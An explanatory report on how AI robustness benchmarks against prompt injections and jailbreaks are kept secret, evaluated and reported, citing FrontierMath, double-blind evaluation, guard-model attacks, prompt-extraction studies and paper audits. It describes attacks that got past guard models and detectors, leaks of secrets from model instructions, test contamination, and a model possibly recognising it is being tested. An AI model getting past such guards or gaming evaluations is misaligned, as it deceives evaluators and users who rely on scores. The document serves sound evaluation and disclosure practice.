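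An evaluator may also have a financial interest in the result. Scale AI sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues worry that this data could resemble the test and give those companies an advantage, even if they never see a test question. AILuminate has a milder form of the problem. Employees of companies that develop AI models, including Google, Meta and NVIDIA, helped write the benchmark, and sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the first results. Their involvement brought expertise and money, but outsiders have reason to ask which contributors saw the hidden prompts.

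### Who had seen FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, shows why an evaluator should disclose who has access to a secret test. The research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems unpublished. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, far more than earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

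In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, but not to the solutions for a smaller holdout set. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. But a developer can keep a promise not to train on a test and still tune to it, for example by scoring several versions of a model and releasing the best one. A reader in December would also have assumed that a secret benchmark was secret from the company reporting the score. The holdout set was the right remedy because Epoch could use it to compare a model's results on problems OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. The score OpenAI announced came from its own testing, so it couldn't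 provide that comparison.

### Double-blind evaluation

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical way to keep a test secret from the developer without giving the evaluator the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the MLCommons consortium, OpenMined and AVERI. The partners test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks in Confidential Space, a part of Google's cloud service that hides the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluator.

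Such systems rely on confidential computing, in which a processor keeps part of its memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. In general, an evaluation of this kind works as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will load the model, give it the prompts and report the results.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the prompts. Each keeps its own key.
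3. The program starts inside the protected memory, and the hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running. This is called attestation.
4. Each side checks the statement. If it matches the agreed program, they release their keys to the protected memory.
5. The program decrypts the weights and the prompts there, runs the test and sends out only what both sides have agreed to.

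The last step needs particular care because an answer often repeats much of the question, so a developer that received the model's answers could reconstruct many of the prompts. But the evaluator needs to read at least some answers to check the scoring. Isaac and colleagues' announcement specifies who can't see the weights and the prompts, but not who receives the answers.

Google previously relied on contracts and on promises not to log prompts. Encryption is an improvement because the evaluator no longer has to trust everyone at Google with access to the server logs. But the evaluator still has to trust the maker of the processor, the cloud service and the program that handles the decrypted data. In this pilot, Google owns both the cloud service and the model being tested. Attestation should make it hard for Google to substitute another program unnoticed, but a machine run by somebody else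 would be more convincing.

The evaluator also needs evidence that the model in the protected memory is the one customers use. Attestation can identify a file of weights, but a product may add a system prompt and filters or switch to new weights later. If the evaluator has already sent the same prompts to an ordinary server, running the test in protected memory can't undo that leak. It also doesn't stop a developer from learning from repeated scores, or a model from recognising that it is being tested.

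The claim that the pilot is the world's first comes from Google, whose announcement includes no scores. The method may be most useful when the test questions are themselves dangerous, such as questions about cyberattacks, because a government can test a company's model without showing the company what the government knows.

### Checking a test that outsiders can't read

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found the faults in AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench because anyone can read those benchmarks. Similar faults in a hidden test may go unnoticed for years. If the judge gives credit only for refusing a harmless prompt, a model that answers it helpfully will lose points, and its developer won't be able to see why. Researchers also can't see which questions a model failed, so they may not notice that a low score comes from one badly written category.

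It is just as hard to check whether the hidden prompts resemble real use. Ghosh and colleagues did not compare AILuminate's prompts with those that people send to real chatbots, or take any prompts from systems in use. The hidden prompts may therefore be correct and still differ from what a company's chatbot will receive. Secrecy didn't cause this problem, but it means that only MLCommons can compare the hidden prompts with real ones.

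Some researchers want to publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly writing new questions. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, publishes almost all its prompts, answers and scoring code, although its medical version withholds some items to protect patients. Others think only full secrecy can protect a test from models that memorise so much. Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which the organiser keeps the questions and scoring thresholds secret but must publish its method and evidence that the test works. They cite the SAT, an American university admission test, whose organiser keeps current questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict students' university grades.

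An organisation that runs a security benchmark could publish similar evidence, such as whether systems that score better on its hidden test later suffer fewer successful attacks. This would be hard to measure, because companies don't report every attack and popular systems attract more of them. But a buyer would learn more from it than from the number of secret prompts.

Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models in which hiding part of a scoring rule reduces gaming. Suppose a developer knows that a test covers jailbreaks and prompt injections but not which will count for more. Working only on jailbreaks is then risky, so the developer has a reason to improve its defences against both. The benefit depends on the models' assumptions, and a hidden rule also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the organiser has chosen strange weights.

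An organiser can release old questions for outsiders to check once new ones have replaced them. The deepfake contest's organisers released the half of their hidden set that showed paid actors, so other researchers can look for errors in it. They didn't release the other half, which was internet videos on which the winning detectors did little better than guessing.

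## What a robustness report has to disclose

People who can't see a test's questions depend on what its organiser publishes about them. Readers of results from a public test are often not much better off, because even an accurate score can mislead if the report doesn't explain how the evaluators obtained it. Reports could include most of the missing facts in a sentence each.

### One result, written twice

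In an invented example, a company sells an assistant that reads and answers email. Its website announces that a new filter has cut the success rate of prompt injections to 0%. A full report of the same work might read:

> We froze version 2.3 of the filter, the version our customers use, on 1 June. We then paid a testing firm to write 100 injections, 25 in each of four attack families. Nobody who built the filter saw them before the test, and we scored the filter on them once. Our training data include other attacks from two of the families. The testers knew that we had a filter but not how it worked, and they tried each injection once without feedback. None succeeded against the filter, while 14 succeeded without it, 12 of them from the two families in our training data. The firm then attacked ten email tasks for a week, with full knowledge of the filter and up to 200 attempts per task,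 and succeeded on six. We set the filter's threshold on our own staff's email, aiming to flag 1% of harmless messages, but it flagged 4% of them on customers' email. The assistant completed 81 of 100 ordinary tasks without the filter and 74 with it.

The website and the full report are both true, but they support different decisions. A buyer who reads only the website may conclude that prompt injections no longer work. The full report describes a filter that stops ready-made attacks of familiar kinds but often fails against someone who studies it. It also shows that the 0% reveals little about attack families outside the filter's training data. Of the 50 such attacks tested, 48 failed even without the filter, so only two could provide evidence that it helps.

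### What 0 successes in 100 attempts allows

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 100 independent attempts gets past a filter, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true attack success rate is about 3%. A filter with that rate would still score 0 out of 100 in about one of every 20 tests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

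An attack success rate of 3% can matter a great deal if attackers can keep trying. With 50 independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

Near-copies don't count as independent attempts. If the 100 injections are rewordings of five templates, and each template works in every wording or in none, the limit rises from 3% to 45%.

The calculation also applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the 100 in the test. The six successes in the firm's week of adaptive attacks don't contradict the result of 0 successes out of 100, because the firm chose those attacks after studying the filter.

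Kanwat follows good practice by reporting 0 successes in 75 attempts as "0% [0%, 5%]". (The formula above gives 4%. Kanwat's interval allows for error in both directions, which makes it slightly wider.)

NIST's publication AI 800-3 makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on similar questions. As ExecutiveGov reports, the two may differ and need separate calculations. In the example, the score on the fixed set is 0%, and the 3% limit applies to similar attacks. For estimates of this kind, NIST favours statistical models that can allow for differences in difficulty between questions, and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks. However, those benchmarks contain ordinary questions, which don't change in response to a model's answers the way attacks can.

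### Nine facts and the mistakes they prevent

| What the report should state | What a reader may otherwise assume |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators held out, and from whom | The attacks were of a new kind, when only the wording was new |
| When the builders froze the defence, and which version they tested | The score describes the product on sale |
| How many times anyone scored a version of the defence on the test | The best of thirty versions is a typical one |
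| Any overlap between test and training data | The defence recognises attacks in general, when it has memorised these |
| The attacker's knowledge, feedback and budget | An attack that failed once would also fail after a week's work |
| How the builders set the threshold, and on what data | The filter will flag as few harmless messages in use as it did in the test |
| The false positive rate and the benign utility | The protection costs nothing |
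| Results for each attack family | The average holds for every family |
| Who ran the test and who paid | The testers had no stake in the result |

Some of these facts need more detail than builders usually give. The word "held-out", for example, means little unless the report specifies who couldn't see the data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). A Scale executive said it was essential to use questions the models had never seen. But Scale has now run about 30 models on them. Anyone reading a DualChem score next year will need to know whether any of those models ran on their developers' servers, where the developers could have logged the questions.

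The version of the language model behind a defence matters, as does the version of the defence itself. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) hid a secret in a model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the secret in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which version was tested. Compression can matter even more. With one software package, the open model CodeLlama leaked the secret in 18% of attempts at full precision and 70% when its parameters were compressed to 2 bits each.

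A threshold is the score above which a detector flags a prompt. *Beyond AUROC* tested whether thresholds set on one kind of harmless text also work on another. The researchers set the threshold of MTK, a jailbreak detector, to flag about 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. When they set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, the false positive rate on Llama 2 was close to 5%, but the average detection rate across 12 attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. A report that gave only the 96.5% detection rate would greatly overstate MTK's usefulness.

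Even a low false positive rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs. If there are 100 harmless inputs for every attack, the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones, so about half its alarms are false.

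Results for each family matter because a good average can hide a complete failure on one of them. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUC of 0.94 on one family of jailbreaks but caught only 11% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%. A slightly lower threshold, with a false positive rate of 7.6%, would have caught them all, because nearly all of that family's scores lie just below the first threshold. The AUC doesn't show this.

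Builders should also count each random restart as a version when they report how often they scored a defence. MTK's published code fixes a random seed, which determines, among other things, the example prompts that the detector uses for comparison. *Beyond AUROC* tried about 50 seeds. The published seed had the highest average AUC on three of the four language models and the second highest on the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about how MTK's builders chose that seed. The average AUC varied little between seeds, but on one model the detection rate for a single family ranged from 0% to 100%.

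In the email example, the company's payment to the testing firm doesn't discredit the result, since somebody has to pay for thorough testing. A reader should worry more if the company could stop the firm from publishing. A company that commissions three tests and releases only the most favourable one has in effect chosen the best of three versions, even if each firm did honest work.

### How often papers leave these facts out

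Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes in machine learning. Two reviewers read each paper independently and gave the researchers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. The audit covered about a decade of work and appeared at one of those conferences in 2022.

The reviewers found at least some data snooping in 73% of the papers, meaning that a system benefited from information its builders wouldn't have in practice. For example, researchers may have chosen settings on the test set or trained on data from after the test period. Every paper made at least three of the ten mistakes, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances.

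Sometimes the reviewers couldn't tell whether a paper contained a mistake, because the researchers hadn't explained how they tuned their settings or divided their data. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the test was held out.

Arp and colleagues picked the 30 papers to cover many topics, so the sample isn't random. They contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and the 49 who responded agreed with 63% of the findings on average. All 49 accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

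Evertz and colleagues carried out a similar audit of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024. About half the papers study the security of language models, and the rest use language models for tasks such as finding flaws in software. These are some of the results:

- In 47 papers (65%), test data had leaked into the training data or had probably done so. In 27 of these, the evidence is only circumstantial, for example because the test data were already online when the developer collected the model's training data.
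- In 53 papers (74%), the researchers didn't identify the model precisely enough for others to repeat the work. None of these papers mentioned the problem.
- The papers discussed 15.7% of the mistakes that the reviewers found or thought likely.

The 15.7% is lower than the 22% in the earlier audit, but this doesn't show that reporting has become worse, because the audits used different lists of mistakes and different kinds of papers. Neither audit checked whether papers stated the attacker's budget or who paid for the test.

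Evertz and colleagues also found that adding 20% of the test data to a model's further training raised its F1 score for finding software flaws by 0.08 to 0.11. Many papers claim improvements of about that size, so a reader who doesn't know that test data leaked into training could easily mistake the higher score for progress.

### Admitting that the plan changed

A researcher can meet every requirement in the table and still mislead readers by choosing which tests to report after seeing the results. For example, a researcher could run ten tests and report only the three that went well, describing each of them perfectly. One remedy is to write down the tests and predictions in advance, and then report every departure from the plan.

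In an appendix to the study of guard models that judge the wrong text, Kanwat lists four changes to the plan for the benchmark and the defence. The first three added repeat measurements, replaced one attack with a stronger version that Kanwat had found using training data, and reduced computation. Kanwat made the fourth after a first round of results, and calls it "a deviation made with test results in view".

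The fourth change introduced the test with withheld decoys, which is the study's main evidence that the trained guard generalises. It also introduced the automated search that got past the trained guard on 47 of 50 requests, which weakens any suspicion that Kanwat added the decoy test because it was likely to go well. One search in the original plan, which tried known forms of the attack, got past the guard on only 4 of 50. The plan also included an attack that beat the guard on all 20 requests Kanwat tried, but that attack needs access to the guard's internal calculations. The new search needs only the guard's score, so it showed that an attacker with less access could also succeed.

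A change of plan may improve the test and isn't a reason to dismiss a result, but readers need to know about it to judge which way it might have moved the score. This change also had a drawback, because Kanwat saved computation by training some versions of the guard only once instead of three times.

The appendix lists 23 predictions and planned analyses with their outcomes. The data confirmed 11 and contradicted 4, and the others were only partly supported, inconclusive or never properly tested. For instance, Kanwat had expected neutralising the imitation labels to stop the attack, but it still succeeded 88% to 93% of the time. In another entry, Kanwat admits that a decoy meant to be harmful hardly registered as harmful with the guard, so the comparison that relied on it was invalid.

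Kanwat is equally careful in reporting how the defence affects performance on ordinary text. One version of the trained guard was almost as good as the original at sorting such text, with an AUC 0.010 lower. Kanwat had promised to claim no meaningful loss only if the whole margin of error stayed within 0.01. The true loss could be as large as 0.041, so the appendix says "not confirmed", where many papers would have made the claim.

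Without outside evidence, readers still have to take a researcher's word for the date of the plan. A company can provide that evidence by giving its plan to an outside organisation before testing begins, or by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan's text. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long document, but once the company releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text hasn't changed.

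### What the guidance covers

Most current guidance concerns what models can do rather than how well defences hold up against attackers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from researchers at Princeton, the introduction says that the draft focuses on capabilities but that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. They want NIST to widen that scope and treat reliability as a goal in its own right.

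AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, so a developer that follows it could report results from a static attack set well. It doesn't cover a week of adaptive attacks by a testing firm, and NIST says it expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation.

NAAIMES (2026), a practice document from an international network for AI measurement, explicitly excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. A report on prompt injections against an email agent would fall under all three exclusions, although the document says that many of its practices apply to agents.

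The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards are closer to what a robustness report needs. Under these principles, a developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, gather evidence that they do, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why all this is sufficient. The first step is especially useful because the developer must say which attackers it has in mind before it presents a score. But the principles cover misuse by users, so they fit jailbreaks better than prompt injections, in which the user is usually the victim.

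STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, sets out what a developer should disclose about tests of a model's dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist-like requirements for reporting how a developer built and scored a test would also suit a robustness report. STREAM wasn't designed for defences, so a developer would have to add the false positive rate and the attacker's budget.

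For now, a developer that wants to report a prompt-injection test properly has to combine parts of several documents. The table above could be a starting point, since it applies to any defence with a score.

### What developers say about their own tests

Many readers first see a prompt-injection score in a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. Two of OpenAI's cards, both mentioned at the start, show how much a short qualification can affect the way readers interpret a score. The GPT-5.2 card notes that the test data are splits of the training data. Without that note, a reader would probably take its 99.7% as a measure of how well the model resists new attacks.

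The GPT-5.6 card calls the injections behind its perfect score "known", but readers can't tell from that word alone whether OpenAI had trained the model on those injections, on similar ones, or on neither. OpenAI was more specific about its tests with GPT-Red. It reported that the environments were held out, and its account of the training shows that the attacker was not held out.

If a card doesn't say whether the test attacks were in the training data, it is safest to treat the score as a result on a development set. This may be unfair to a developer that kept them separate and forgot to mention it, but the developer can correct this with one sentence. A reader who wrongly assumes they were kept separate may give an agent access to a bank account because of a score on memorised attacks.

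### Openness without helping attackers

Developers have two good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of a successful attack can help criminals repeat it, and published test questions soon become training data. But most of the nine facts raise neither problem. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing who paid for a test, when the developers froze the defence or how many harmless emails it flags.

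Results for each attack family are more sensitive. If a report states that translated requests get through 40% of the time, attackers will start translating. The developer can publish the highest rate without naming the family, and add the name once it has fixed the weakness. It can also describe how it set a threshold and give the resulting false positive rate without revealing the threshold.

Arp and colleagues recommend testing a defence, where possible, against attackers who know how it works. Secrecy can help a little, as it did for MELON, but Nasr and colleagues usually got past MELON even without knowing its design, so disclosure was not its main problem. A developer that relies on secrecy should at least report how the defence performs against attackers who know its design.

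A developer can release the sensitive material in stages:

1. It gives the details of a successful attack to the companies whose products are vulnerable, and allows them time to respond.
2. It publishes the nine facts with the score, describing the attacks only by type.
3. It gives an outside evaluator the full attacks, the test set and the records of every run. The evaluator publishes a statement on whether they support the score.
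4. It releases the old test questions once new ones have replaced them.

The waiting time in the first stage depends on what attackers already know. In October 2026, before releasing the paper, Kanwat told the vendors of all five guard models about the attack, but didn't wait for fixes, because an informal description had been public since September. None of the vendors had replied by the time Kanwat finished the paper.

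The third stage is for the hardest cases, where the public can't safely see any of the evidence. It works only if the evaluator can see everything, including unsuccessful versions and tests the developer chose not to report. An evaluator who receives only the final test set can confirm the score but can't tell whether it was the best of thirty. The evaluator must also be free to publish a negative finding, and the developer should state how it chose and paid the evaluator.

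A public body could take on some of this work. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme, due to start in the summer of 2026, in which NIST tests models on data that developers can't see. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks. The programme evaluates models in general, but the same arrangement could work for testing defences against a set of attacks. The developer would not need to publish the attacks, and the public would get a score from an organisation that doesn't sell the product.
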